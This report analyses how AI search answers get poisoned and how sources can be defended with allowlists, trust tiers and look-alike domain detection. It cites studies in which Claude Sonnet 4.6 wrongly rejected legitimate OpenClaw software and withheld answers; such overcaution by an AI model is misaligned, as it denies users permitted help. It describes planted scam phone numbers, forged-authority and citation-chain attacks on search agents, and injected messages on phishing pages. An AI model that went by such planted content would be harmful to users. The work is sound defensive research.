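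Some of this material reached an AI answer. A page on the University of California, Riverside's site described a cat cafe in Portland that did not exist. When 404 Media searched for the cafe by name, the link to the page was dead, but Google's AI Overview still presented the cafe as "a popular destination for cat lovers". Searching for an invented name makes the false page very easy to find, so this case is weak evidence about ordinary searches. It does show that an AI answer can repeat a claim after the source page is gone. Removing the university from an allowlist that day would have stopped new fetches, but a system would also have needed to delete any text it had stored.

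A more serious use of the same weakness is to publish fake telephone numbers. In July 2025, ZeroFox found PDF files with false contact details for various companies on the University of Michigan's file-sharing service. Dozens had appeared within 24 hours. Similar files were on other university sites and the site of Pennsylvania's gaming regulator. Many had questions as titles, such as how to reach a person at a particular company. The scammers posted links and copies on Goodreads and Pastebin to help search engines find the files. ZeroFox reports that Gemini and Google presented one of these numbers as a legitimate contact.

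At least some of these files seem to have come through upload forms that anyone could use, which would make this closer to open publishing than to hacking. ZeroFox advises site owners to require a login for uploads, block bots and watch for sudden increases in new documents. It also says Gemini and Copilot score sources partly by domain and tend to trust .edu and .gov sites. That may be true, but ZeroFox reports no test that separates the effect of the domain from the effect of posting the same number in so many places.

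In December 2025, another security company, Aurascape, described scammers who planted fake phone numbers for airline reservations on compromised government and university sites, and on YouTube and Yelp. Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews gave users those numbers, as Gizmodo also reported. Aurascape believes this was the first real campaign of its kind, although ZeroFox had described a very similar one, also involving a travel company, five months earlier. Both companies sell security products, but their accounts agree that text on a real institution's domain reached AI answers.

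Narrower host entries would have prevented some of this. An allowlist with developer.nvidia.com in place of nvidia.com would have blocked the spam on the events site. It would also exclude Nvidia's other genuine subdomains, and somebody would have to update it when Nvidia moves its documentation. A narrower entry gives no protection if an attacker gets into the listed host.

Operators can also keep separate lists for different subjects. A system that looks up airline telephone numbers needs the airlines' own sites, not a university's file store or a gaming regulator's site. This restriction would have kept out the planted PDFs even though the domains were genuine. However, operators would have to maintain each list, and the system would need a way to decide which list a question belongs to. That would be hard for a general-purpose assistant but not for a company's travel-booking agent.

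### Removing unused entries

Allowlists tend to grow because a missing site causes a visible failure and an unnecessary one usually does not. Claude Code's option to stop asking about a domain contributes to this growth. Each extra entry is another site that could deliver hostile content through a change of ownership, a subdomain or an upload form.

If the system logs which entry allowed each page, the operator can start by finding entries that have supplied nothing for six months and removing them. Some will be sources for rare but important questions, such as a poison centre or a recall notice, so a person should review them before any are removed. It also helps to record who added each entry and why, so that others can tell whether the reason still applies.

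This review could have caught the fault behind ForcedLeak without checking registration records. The domain my-salesforce-cms.com had lapsed before Noma's researchers bought it, so it could not have been supplying any images that Salesforce needed.

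## What do trust tiers stop, and what do they leave open?

Trust tiers can stop many weak pages from outweighing one official source if every site is in the right tier and software applies the tiers by a fixed rule. They protect much less when a model has to judge which sources have authority. In one 2026 experiment, inventing an authority and backing it with two pages that cited it got the attacker's product recommended in 37% of cases on average. Tiers also don't help when no trusted page covers the question, and strict tiers exclude many legitimate small sites.

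### How a source gets its tier

An operator can assign tiers by hand. This works like an allowlist with more than two levels, so a misspelled domain does not get the tier of the listed domain it resembles. Someone has to keep the list up to date.

A rating dataset covers more sites. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *CRED-1*, combined two public lists of problem sites into a free dataset of 2,672 domains. Each domain gets a score from five signals, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

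*S* = 0.50 × category + 0.15 × rating + 0.15 × fact-checks + 0.05 × popularity + 0.05 × age.

The category counts most. A site labelled fake gets 0 for it, an unreliable one 0.2, a mixed one 0.5 and a reliable one 1. If a signal is missing, its weight goes to the category. (The five weights add up to 0.90 rather than 1.)

A look-alike registered last week will not be in this dataset. Loth and colleagues warn that a site's absence means "unknown", not "reliable", because they collected only sites with known credibility problems, apart from a handful that turned out to be reliable. The lowest tier is a safer default for unlisted sites than a neutral 0.5, which would rank the new look-alike above at least 1,329 sites whose problems are already on record.

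Datasets of this kind are also a poor guide to impostors, because they mostly list sites that publish misleading material under their own names. The median domain in CRED-1 is 14 years old, and Google's Safe Browsing service, which looks for malware and phishing, flagged only two of the dataset's 2,672 domains.

The third option is to have a model assign the score. *ReliableRAG* (2026) describes an evaluator model that rates each document from 0 to 10. To test it, the researchers added three false documents per question, all supporting the same wrong answer. They also tested a best case in which every Wikipedia document got 10 and every false one got 1. This shows how well the rest of the system works when the false documents are already known. A live system has only the evaluator's scores, and an attacker can write the text that the evaluator reads.

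A middle tier may be especially hard for a model to assign. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built an artificial web for testing AI agents and left out sites of medium credibility because models in pilot tests struggled to distinguish them from sites of high or low credibility.

### Filter, weight or instruction

Once every source has a tier, a system can use the tiers in three ways. It can filter out everything below a chosen tier, which in effect creates an allowlist. It can weight the ranking so that trusted pages appear higher in the results. Or it can instruct the model which kinds of source to believe and leave the remaining judgments to the model.

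Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a ranking weight. Their formula multiplies the similarity between a question *q* and a document *d* by a fixed weight λ for the type of source *s*:

score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × λ(*s*).

On a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the average number of good results in the top five from 2.4 to 3.6 (a rise in precision from 0.48 to 0.72).

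Multiplying a page's similarity by its tier weight caps the score of a low-tier page. If similarity cannot exceed 1 and the lowest tier has a weight of 0.2, a page in that tier can never score more than 0.2, however carefully the attacker matches its wording to the question. An official page with a similarity of 0.7 and a weight of 1 will always rank above it. But if the system passes five pages to the model and only one is official, low-tier pages can fill the other four places. The weight has no effect after that, and the model may treat all five pages alike.

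The health test was also based on the assumption that the documents' metadata showed which sources had low credibility. A copied site's metadata point to the wrong publisher, so the result provides little evidence about impostors.

### An illustration with three weights

In an example with weights picked for easy arithmetic, official sites have a weight of 1.0, established news and reference sites 0.6, and everything else 0.2. One official page gives the true answer to a question, and the attacker's pages give a false one.

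Suppose the system adds up the weights behind each answer. Six low-tier pages then score 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and beat the official page's 1.0. To win, the attacker needs more pages than the top weight divided by the bottom weight, which is five here. Cutting the bottom weight to 0.05 raises the number of pages needed from six to 21, which an attacker with a language model can still easily produce.

Under strict priority, the system answers from the highest tier that has any page on the question and ignores the tiers below, so no number of low-tier pages can override the official page. Within the tier it uses, the system chooses the answer with the most support.

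Either rule can count pages or publishers. The table shows which answer wins in each of four cases, with the summed scores for the true and false answers in brackets.

| The attacker has | Added scores, every page counts | Added scores, each publisher counts once | Strict priority, every page counts | Strict priority, each publisher counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six low-tier pages on one site | False (1.0 to 1.2) | True (1.0 to 0.2) | True | True |
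| Six low-tier pages on six sites | False (1.0 to 1.2) | False (1.0 to 1.2) | True | True |
| One page on a copied site, wrongly in the top tier | Tie (1.0 to 1.0) | Tie (1.0 to 1.0) | Tie | Tie |
| Three pages on that copied site | False (1.0 to 3.0) | Tie (1.0 to 1.0) | False | Tie |

Counting each publisher once stops an attacker from winning with many pages on a single site. It does not stop an attacker with six sites if the software treats each registrable domain as a separate publisher. Stoner paid $12 for a domain to promote a made-up card-game title, so six would cost $72 at that price. Grouping domains by owner would be better, but registration records often hide the owner. Honest publishing causes a similar problem, because forty newspapers that print the same agency report would count as forty publishers even though they share one source.

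The copied site in the top tier is the worst case for strict priority, because a single mistake gives the copy the same rank as the original. If the two sites disagree and the system uses the lower tiers to break the tie, the attacker's six pages still determine the answer. It is safer to show the user both answers with their addresses, or to give neither.

No rule in the table helps if the official page is missing, as it was for Stoner's false championship. Requiring a minimum score is not enough if the rule adds scores, because six low-tier pages total 1.2. The operator would have to require at least one source from a higher tier before the system answers, and accept that some questions will go unanswered.

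### Which publishers AI search systems cite

The companies that run the large AI search systems do not publish tiers like these, but the systems' citations show which publishers they favour. Mochizuki and Noguchi measured this with their content-injection barrier, which rates how hard it is for an outsider to publish under a given name. They counted the official sites of the party in question separately, as primary sources.

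In May 2026 they put 33 questions about each of 13 American and Japanese parties to three systems, under three invented user profiles. That gives 33 × 13 × 3 × 3 = 3,861 answers. The profiles made almost no difference to the citations, but the choice of system made a large one:

- GPT-5 took 67.2% of its citations on US parties, and 83.1% on Japanese ones, from the party's own sites. Low-barrier sources such as social platforms and personal sites supplied at most 0.1%.
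- Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on news media and companies, which supplied 59.3% of its US citations and 37.1% of its Japanese ones.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash used low-barrier sources most, for 12.9% of its US citations and 17.2% of its Japanese ones.

These figures measure exposure, not successful attacks. The researchers planted no false pages, and a system that cites Reddit may still reject a false claim there. Low-barrier pages also had less influence than their number suggests. They made up 17.2% of Gemini's citations on Japanese parties but only 9.8% by amount of answer text.

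The figures also do not show how a system would treat a look-alike domain. GPT-5's preference for official sites would protect it from a false Reddit post, but it could favour a convincing copy of a party's site if the model identifies official sites by their appearance. A fake newspaper belongs in the low-barrier class because its owner can publish anything there, but a classifier that mistakes it for a real one will put it in the medium-barrier class. Even the high-barrier class is not fully secure, since scammers have put files on university and government sites.

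Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that ruling parties are more exposed than opposition parties. In GPT-5's answers about the Republican Party, only 10.3% of citations were to the party's own sites, compared with 86.8% for the US opposition parties. But three of the four opposition parties were the Greens, the Libertarians and the Constitution Party, which other publishers write about far less, so the gap may have more to do with a party's size than with whether it is in power. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, also suggests this, because both large US parties had low shares of primary sources, though GPT-5's answers about the Democrats were a partial exception.

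The earlier study used 4,200 answers from September 2025, when primary sources supplied 43.9% of GPT-5's US citations and low-barrier sources supplied 30.9% of Gemini's. Both systems therefore look less exposed in 2026, while Claude's share of primary sources fell from 28.1% to 16.5%. However, the questions and the version of Gemini also changed between the two studies.

Part of the difference between systems arises before the model chooses which sources to cite. The 2026 study compared each system's citations with the top ten results from Brave Search, a stand-in for the undisclosed search engines behind the three products. For questions about the Republicans, official party pages were already rare in the search results, and their share of Claude's citations differed from their share of the results by only 0.3 percentage points on average, though with so few official pages in either list,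 the difference could hardly have been large. For GPT-5, the difference was 22 to 50 points, depending on the country and type of party. GPT-5 may write better queries, use a different search engine or choose sources more strictly, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

A tier weight applied after the search cannot raise the rank of an official page that the search did not return. A second search confined to official domains would fix that, but it adds a query.

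### Forged authorities and false agreement

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured successful attacks in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* Their test framework, SearchGEO, inserts false pages into stored Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For one question about supplements for type 2 diabetes, the false pages promote an invented product called GlucoBalance Pro. The attack succeeds if the model recommends the product, even if it also advises consulting a doctor.

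Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean results and once under each of six attack conditions, which makes 7 × 44 = 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks. Three conditions used hidden instructions, hidden claims or a misleading search summary, and none of these worked more than 2.4% of the time on average. The other three manipulated signs of trust:

- Forged authority. One page looks institutional, for example a systematic review in a journal that does not exist. It succeeded in 14.2% of cases.
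- Apparent consensus. Three pages of different kinds, such as a news article, a review and a forum thread, agree without mentioning one another. This succeeded in 24.8%.
- Authority with a citation chain. A review cites the forged authority, and a forum post cites both. This succeeded in 37.2%.

Across all six conditions, the attack success rate ranged from zero against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the rates for six of the models that were successfully attacked at least once, and the overall figure covers all six conditions.

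| Model | Overall | Forged authority | Apparent consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

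The first search in every attack case always returned the false pages, so the rates don't reflect how hard it is to get a page to rank. The researchers also barred the false pages from impersonating real institutions, so the test covers only invented authorities. A copy of a real medical journal might mislead the model more often if it recognizes the journal's name, or less often if it detects that the address is wrong.

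A handmade list of domains would put all of these false pages in the bottom tier, and strict priority would keep them from outweighing any page in a higher tier. But a question such as which password manager to buy has no official answer. If no trusted page compares the products, the forged review may be the best evidence the system has.

Against Gemini 3 Flash, the apparent-consensus attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one false page, 55% with two distinct pages and 77% with three. Repeating the same institutional page up to three times made almost no difference, and neither did moving the false pages from the top of the results to the bottom. An attacker facing this model therefore gains by opening several sites, and counting by domain does not stop this.

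The two most robust models seem to have resisted the attack for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the false pages looked coordinated and based its answers on the other pages. Even so, eight of its 264 answers moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim, though without recommending the product. GPT-5.4-mini rarely searched more than once, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on what it had learned in training. That works for diabetes, which training data covers extensively, but not for a subject the data doesn't cover.

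### A defence prompt, and rejecting the real thing

The researchers then gave three of the weaker models a defence prompt. In it they set out five tiers of evidence, told the model to check that domains were authentic, required two or three independent sources for any claim, and warned that web pages might be hostile. In a separate test, they ran the same models in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with settings close to the defaults.

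| Model and attack | No defence | Defence prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, overall | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, forged authority | 27.3% | 25.0% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, citation chain | 65.9% | 68.2% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, overall | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, forged authority | 22.7% | 18.2% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, citation chain | 61.4% | 45.5% | 40.9% |
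| MiniMax-M2.7, overall | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, forged authority | 25.0% | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, citation chain | 45.5% | 25.0% | 43.2% |

The prompt lowered the overall rate for all three models. It didn't help against the citation chain on Gemini 3 Flash, where the rate rose by 2.3 points, or one case out of 44. That attack supplies the authority and two further agreeing sources that the prompt calls for. Because the prompt combined several kinds of advice, the test can't show how much the tiers contributed.

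The OpenClaw framework more than doubled the success rate of forged authorities against Gemini 3 Flash and halved it against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Chen and colleagues did not work out which part of the framework was responsible. A developer who tested either model without the framework would not have predicted these changes.

A sceptical model can also reject things that are real, which the main test could not show because its targets were all invented. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend skills, which are add-on packages for an agent, in ten OpenClaw scenarios with serious consequences, such as booking travel without supervision. With clean search results, Claude wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe in eight of the ten scenarios and gave no useful answer in any. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When three false pages promoted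 an invented skill, Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the exact command to install it every time.

Neither model distinguished real skills from invented ones here. Claude's refusals depended partly on the stakes. In read-only versions of four scenarios, it stopped denying that the software was legitimate, though it still withheld a useful answer in three. The refusals also seemed specific to OpenClaw, since Claude made no such error in 11 clean tests on other tools. Ten scenarios and two models are enough to show that wrongful rejection happens, but not to estimate how often. A low attack rate is therefore an incomplete measure of a source gate, because it doesn't count wrongful rejections.

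### Repetition and the first search result

Models have some preference for institutions even without instructions. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. Each table named an invented source, and the model had to choose an answer. To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers compared the probability *P* of answer A with and without the names:

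source preference = *P*(A, sources named) − *P*(A, no sources named).

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

In this test, a source was only a name above a table, such as the name of a civil registry for an invented town. The name alone influenced the models' answers, though they had no address or record to check, and an attacker can write that name on any page.

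Repeating a table reversed the models' preference for a government source over social media users, and the repetition mattered far more than the number of users behind it. When two users each supplied a table that contradicted one from a government agency, every model preferred the users' version, and the average preference shifted by 33.9 percentage points. Showing one user's table twice had nearly the same effect, at 30.0 points. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the government's version.

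This seems to contradict SearchGEO, where repeating one institutional page had no effect, but the tasks were very different. Schuster and colleagues forced a choice between two equally plausible details about something absent from the model's training data, and showed exact duplicates with little else around them. SearchGEO's model had up to ten search results, could search again and could recommend something else. Removing duplicate text before it reaches the model takes little effort and would guard against repetition if it does have an effect. Counting each publisher once in a score is not enough if all the copies stay in the model's context.

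Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually too little to restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, training combined with a prompt cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% in one comparison and kept 72.5% of the model's original preference for the government source.

In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model favoured one kind of source when answering questions but named the other when asked directly which was more credible. Building tiers from a model's stated preferences would be simpler, but those tiers might not match the sources it favours in practice.

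Shah and Ozgur tested the effect of a single false page among many true ones. Their artificial web had 15,476 articles on 77 sites, all about invented laws, companies and events, so the models could not answer from memory. Agents could search and read freely for up to 100 rounds. In the attack condition, the first search returned an extra article as the top result, written to contradict the true answer to the question.

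| | Normal search | One false article at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% correct | 18.2% correct |
| o3 | 48.4% correct | 16.7% correct |
| o1 | 39.0% correct | 8.4% correct |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% correct | 3.8% correct |
| People (50 questions) | 98% correct | 93% correct |

The models did not search harder when they met the contradiction, even though the prompt had told them that some sources were unreliable and advised them to compare several. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls normally and 6.61 under attack. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers.

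In one example, the question was the maximum fine under an invented law. Four articles gave the true figure of $2.5 million, three on high-credibility sites and one on a slightly less credible site. The false article, on a low-credibility site, gave $8.7 million and called the true figure a common mistake. With the weights from the illustration, the true figure scores 3 × 1.0 + 0.6 = 3.6 and the false one scores 0.2. GPT-4o read only the false article and reported $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read the true articles as well and still gave the false figure. A fixed weighted sum would have done better than either model if the software had the right tiers and could extract the figure from each page.

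It is unclear how much the top position mattered. Shah and Ozgur did not test lower positions, and SearchGEO found no significant effect of position with a different model and task. The false article could have misled the models from any position, since it was written for the question and argued against the truth in advance. All the models tested are now old. The human sample was small, but its results show that the questions could be answered from the available pages.

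### What strict tiers shut out

Even a good tier list will omit most of the sites a general assistant encounters. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing, and collected about 124,000 different domains. CRED-1 would have covered only about 2% of these domains, even if every site in it had appeared among them. Security vendors had flagged just 439 of the domains as malicious, so a rule that excluded unrated sites would have removed nearly everything to keep out a small number of dangerous sites.

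About 37% of the domains appeared only in the AI engines' answers. Most of the AI engines tended to cite less popular sites than Google did, so tiers based on popularity would change their answers considerably. This could make the answers better or worse. The study found no general advantage for the AI engines in credibility or safety, but a small site may be the only one that covers a village or a rare disease.

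Ratings can also produce odd tiers. Zhang, Ye and colleagues took credibility scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that mainly rates news sites, and converted them to a scale from −10 to 10. Wikipedia scored −0.9 and bing.com, a search engine, scored 6.3. A filter set at zero would have dropped Wikipedia, which accounted for nearly a third of rated citations. Most of the sites in CRED-1 publish in English, which is a common weakness in this field.

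A system that prefers established publishers also inherits their blind spots. Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people on the margins sometimes know more than the official account includes. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A fixed rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would have favoured *Pravda*.

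The right order also depends on the question. A bank's own site is the best source for its login address but a poor one for judging whether its fees are fair. Mochizuki and Noguchi make the same point about political parties and manufacturers, which may publish only favorable information about themselves. Strict priority suits questions with one official answer, such as a telephone number or the text of a law, where losing coverage does little harm. For product reviews or disputed policies, the system needs several independent publishers, and the operator has to accept a greater risk of false agreement.

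New organisations fare worst under all of these methods. A real clinic that opened last month and a fake copy of a clinic's site both have no rating, little traffic and a recently registered domain. To admit only the real clinic, an operator needs evidence that an impostor can't produce, such as a link to the new site from a health authority's register.

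## How well can look-alike domains be detected automatically?

Software can find most look-alikes of well-known sites, but it may flag so many genuine sites that most of its alerts are wrong. Detection matters mainly for systems that search the open web, because an exact allowlist already blocks any domain that isn't on it. Detection can also help people check an allowlist for look-alikes.

### Spelling and character shapes

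Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into another. Changing "example" to "exampel" takes two substitutions, or one edit if the software counts swapping neighbouring letters as one. A detector measures each new name's distance from the official names and flags it if it is close to any of them.

Edit distance ignores appearance, so replacing a Latin a with a Cyrillic а counts the same as replacing it with a z. Unicode skeletons account for appearance by replacing each character with a standard look-alike, called its prototype. The software flags two different names if their skeletons match. The code in *confusable detection.rs*, from a Rust library, separates accents from letters, substitutes the prototypes, and then separates accents again in case the substitution has added any.

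The prototypes come from a Unicode data file called confusables.txt. According to UnicodeFYI, a reference site, the file maps the Cyrillic а to the Latin a. It also maps m to the two letters rn, which the blogger paultendo discusses in *confusable detection without nfkc*. The skeleton of "example" is therefore "exarnple", which software uses only for comparison.

The table applies both methods to the part of each name before the ending.

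| Look-alike | Edits from "example" | Skeleton | Same skeleton as "example"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling: exampel | 2 | exarnpel | No |
| Cyrillic а: exаmple | 1 | exarnple | Yes |
| rn for m: exarnple | 2 | exarnple | Yes |
| Changed ending: example.test | 0 | exarnple | Yes |
| Added word: example-archive | 8 | exarnple-archive | No |

Both methods match the changed ending, but they would also match a second domain that the same company owns. If the software compares whole addresses, replacing .com with .test adds four edits, and the look-alike may no longer count as close. The software also has to decode Punycode before comparing names, because the Punycode form of the homograph, xn--exmple-4nf, is nine edits from example.

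Skeletons also cause false alarms. The words "modern" and "modem" share the skeleton "rnodern". One project that paultendo examined drops the mapping from "m" to "rn" for this reason, but then it can't match "exarnple" to "example". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), the standard for this kind of check, allows such changes if the developer lists them precisely.

The data file also has gaps. *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, by the same blogger, finds that 377 of the missing characters resemble l, i or j. Attackers could probably use only some of them, since many registries restrict which characters a domain name can contain.

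The difficulty with edit distance is choosing a cut-off. Infoblox, a network-security company, found that a language model mistook the harmless netgeek.com for an imitation of netgear.com. Those two names are two edits apart, as are amazon.com and amzn.com, which Amazon owns, and example and exarnple. Any cut-off on plain edit distance that catches exarnple will therefore also flag netgeek and amzn. Infoblox uses a modified measure that separated netgeek from netgear but still scored amzn as close to amazon.

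### Registration, certificates and page design

Phishing domains tend to be new, so many detectors check the registration date. This check would help against invented domains that attackers have just registered. But genuine new organisations also have new domains, and a fake page on shared hosting uses the host's older domain.

Certificate Transparency logs are public records of the certificates that trusted authorities issue. A company can search them for new domain names that contain its own name, including subdomains, which do not appear in registration records. An attacker can avoid some of these searches with a wildcard certificate, because one for `*.com.attacker.test` covers `example.com.attacker.test` without naming it.

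Certificates can also help show that a suspected look-alike is genuine. Infoblox found that amzn.com and amazon.com share a certificate, name servers and a registrar. The shared certificate is the strongest evidence of common ownership, because an authority should issue it only to someone who has shown control of both domains, whereas registrars and name servers serve many unrelated customers. It is still not conclusive, since a hosting company may obtain one certificate for several customers.

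Other detectors examine the page. Phishpedia, reviewed in *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026), finds logos and matches them to brands. It can flag a page that shows a bank's logo on a domain that does not belong to the bank, even if the domain does not resemble the bank's name. This approach needs reference material for every brand it protects. It would also need to recognise legitimate uses of a logo, such as in a news story about the bank.

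### DomainLynx

No spelling measure connects maps-iphone.cloud with apple.com, but Infoblox's language model did. Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2025), in *DomainLynx*, built a detector that uses this kind of knowledge and checks the model's replies. It works in four steps:

1. Collect new names from certificate logs, domain lookups and lists of registered domains.
2. Pair each name with the most similar of 100,000 popular domains.
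3. Give the model about 100 names at a time, along with the popular domains, and ask which names are imitations.
4. Check the reply. Each batch contains four extra names with obvious answers, such as amazon.com and amzaon.com, and the software repeats the batch if the model gets any of them wrong.

With Llama 3 70B, DomainLynx detected 94.7% of 1,649 look-alikes of the 1,000 most popular sites, each of which at least five security scanners had flagged as malicious. Without the popular domains and reply checks, the model detected 86.8%. Detection improved most for look-alikes with a changed domain ending, from 50.0% to 85.9%, probably because a model can't recognise a wrong ending unless it knows the right one.

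Chiba and colleagues call the 94.7% "accuracy", but it is only a detection rate. The test set contained no genuine domains, so a program that flagged every name would have scored 100%.

The researchers also ran DomainLynx on 2,099,184 names first observed in January 2024. It flagged 34,359, or 1.6%, so the false-alarm rate cannot have been much higher than that. It is much harder to tell how many of the alerts were right. Of the flagged domains, 27.8% were also flagged by at least one of 89 scanners. The researchers checked all 34,359 by hand more than a month later and found no clear sign of a legitimate public service. That does not show that the domains were impostors, because some registered domains never host anything.

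DomainLynx flagged 2.45 times as many names as a set of older, rule-based methods, apparently because it covered more brands. The older methods compared names with only the 1,000 most popular sites and flagged 13,989. DomainLynx flagged 4,930 imitations of sites in that group, so the older rules may have caught more of them. Most of DomainLynx's other alerts concerned less popular sites, which matter for grounded generation because a general assistant cites many of them. Names with added words made up 68.4% of all DomainLynx alerts, so a detector based on edit distance alone would miss the most common type of look-alike.

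A later study, *Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection* (2025), trains a model on patterns in how domain names are altered instead of on fixed lists of domains. It reports high accuracy from a relatively small training set.

### InjectDefuser and its list of official domains

In 2026 the DomainLynx team measured both missed attacks and false alarms for models that read the whole page as well as its address. Their defence, InjectDefuser, first looks for a brand name in the page's title and descriptive tags. It then retrieves that brand's official domains from a database and adds them to the prompt, so the model can compare them with the page's domain. In the prompt, it also splits the address into its parts and marks everything from the page as untrusted. Code then checks that the model's reply has the required format.

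Koide and colleagues made 2,000 fake login pages containing messages to the model, such as a claim that a university had built the site for security training. Without these messages, every model recognised the basic pages as phishing. They counted an attack as successful if the model failed to return a phishing verdict, whether it was deceived, refused to answer or broke the output format. They measured false alarms on 250 genuine but little-known websites.

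| Model | Successful attacks, simple prompt | Successful attacks, InjectDefuser | False alarms, simple prompt | False alarms, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

GPT-5 resisted nearly all the attacks without flagging more genuine sites. Gemma also resisted more attacks but wrongly flagged a quarter of the genuine sites. The researchers also added similar messages to 25 real phishing sites. On these sites, GPT-5 with InjectDefuser failed in 8.9% of cases, which was more often than on the fake pages but far below its 52.0% with the simple prompt. The other three models failed less often on these sites than on the fake pages, but Llama 4 Maverick still failed in 48.0% of cases.

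These results provide little evidence about look-alike names, because the 2,000 fake pages had random letters as their domains. The researchers also tested InjectDefuser's measures together, so it is unclear how much the official domains contributed. A separate test that changed only the address had mixed results. For Grok 4 Fast, InjectDefuser cut successful attacks from 33.5% to 8.0%, but a detailed prompt from earlier work cut them to 2.0%.

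Koide and colleagues treat the database as optional, because its value depends on how complete and current it is, and maintaining it takes work. The model may reject a brand's new regional site if the database lacks it, or accept a new owner's page on a domain that the brand has sold but the database still lists. Someone has to track mergers, new products and expired registrations for every brand on the list. Registration records can suggest changes, and Mashood and Nabeel found them far more useful than a model's memory for deciding who owns a domain.

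The attacker also has some influence over the lookup, because the brand name comes from the page. A copied page that shows the brand name only in an image might not trigger a lookup.

### The defence of Luo and colleagues

Luo and colleagues, who found malicious sites in the answers of seven AI search engines, also built a defence, an agent that checks an answer after the engine has written it. The agent has two tools. One gives GPT-4o the answer with a long prompt about phishing, scams and other risks. The other is a conventional classifier trained on 5,000 phishing addresses and 5,000 legitimate ones. The classifier uses 16 features, including the domain's age, the length of the address and whether the domain contains a hyphen.

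The researchers tested the agent on ten high-risk answers from each engine, meaning answers that cited a malicious site without a warning. Of these 70 answers, 64 were still high-risk after GPT-4o checked them with the prompt alone, compared with 12 after the full agent checked them. The agent used the same prompt, so most of the improvement probably came from the classifier.

The paper's counts imply that the defence labelled 368 of 847 benign addresses as malicious, or about 43%. The paper reports this rate as 34.42% because it divides the 368 false alarms by all 1,069 addresses, including the malicious ones. The agent flagged 576 addresses, so 208 of its alerts were correct. It missed another 14 malicious addresses, which makes 222 malicious and 847 benign.

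Even that figure is unreliable, because two rows of the table are impossible. For Grok, the table lists 138 flagged addresses out of 70. For Perplexity, it lists 89 false alarms among 48 flagged addresses. The other five rows give 217 false alarms among 608 benign addresses, or about 36%. The paper's rate of missed malicious addresses, 1.31%, has the same problem with its denominator. In the five consistent rows, the agent missed 9 of 182 malicious addresses, or 4.9%.

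Some of the classifier's features may explain the false alarms. For example, the classifier treats an address of 54 characters or more as suspicious, but links to ordinary news articles are often longer. In the paper's worked example, a user asked where to download the messaging app LINE. The classifier flagged every address in the answer, and the agent sent the user to the Google and Apple app stores instead. This was good advice, but a classifier that flagged everything would have led to the same result.

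Luo and colleagues argue that strict filtering creates no additional safety concerns. This is reasonable for phishing, but an answer that loses a third of its genuine sources may have to rely on worse ones. In August 2025, Luo, Peng and colleagues published a revised defence in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*. It uses GPT-4.1 and reduces the available information by about 10.7%. This figure measures lost information rather than false alarms, so comparing the two figures does not show how much the detector improved.

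### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a system checks 1,000 addresses, of which five are look-alikes. Its detector catches 98% of look-alikes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine sites. On average, it flags 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 look-alikes and 995 × 0.05 = 49.75 genuine sites. The share of alerts that are correct is

4.9 / (4.9 + 49.75) ≈ 9%.

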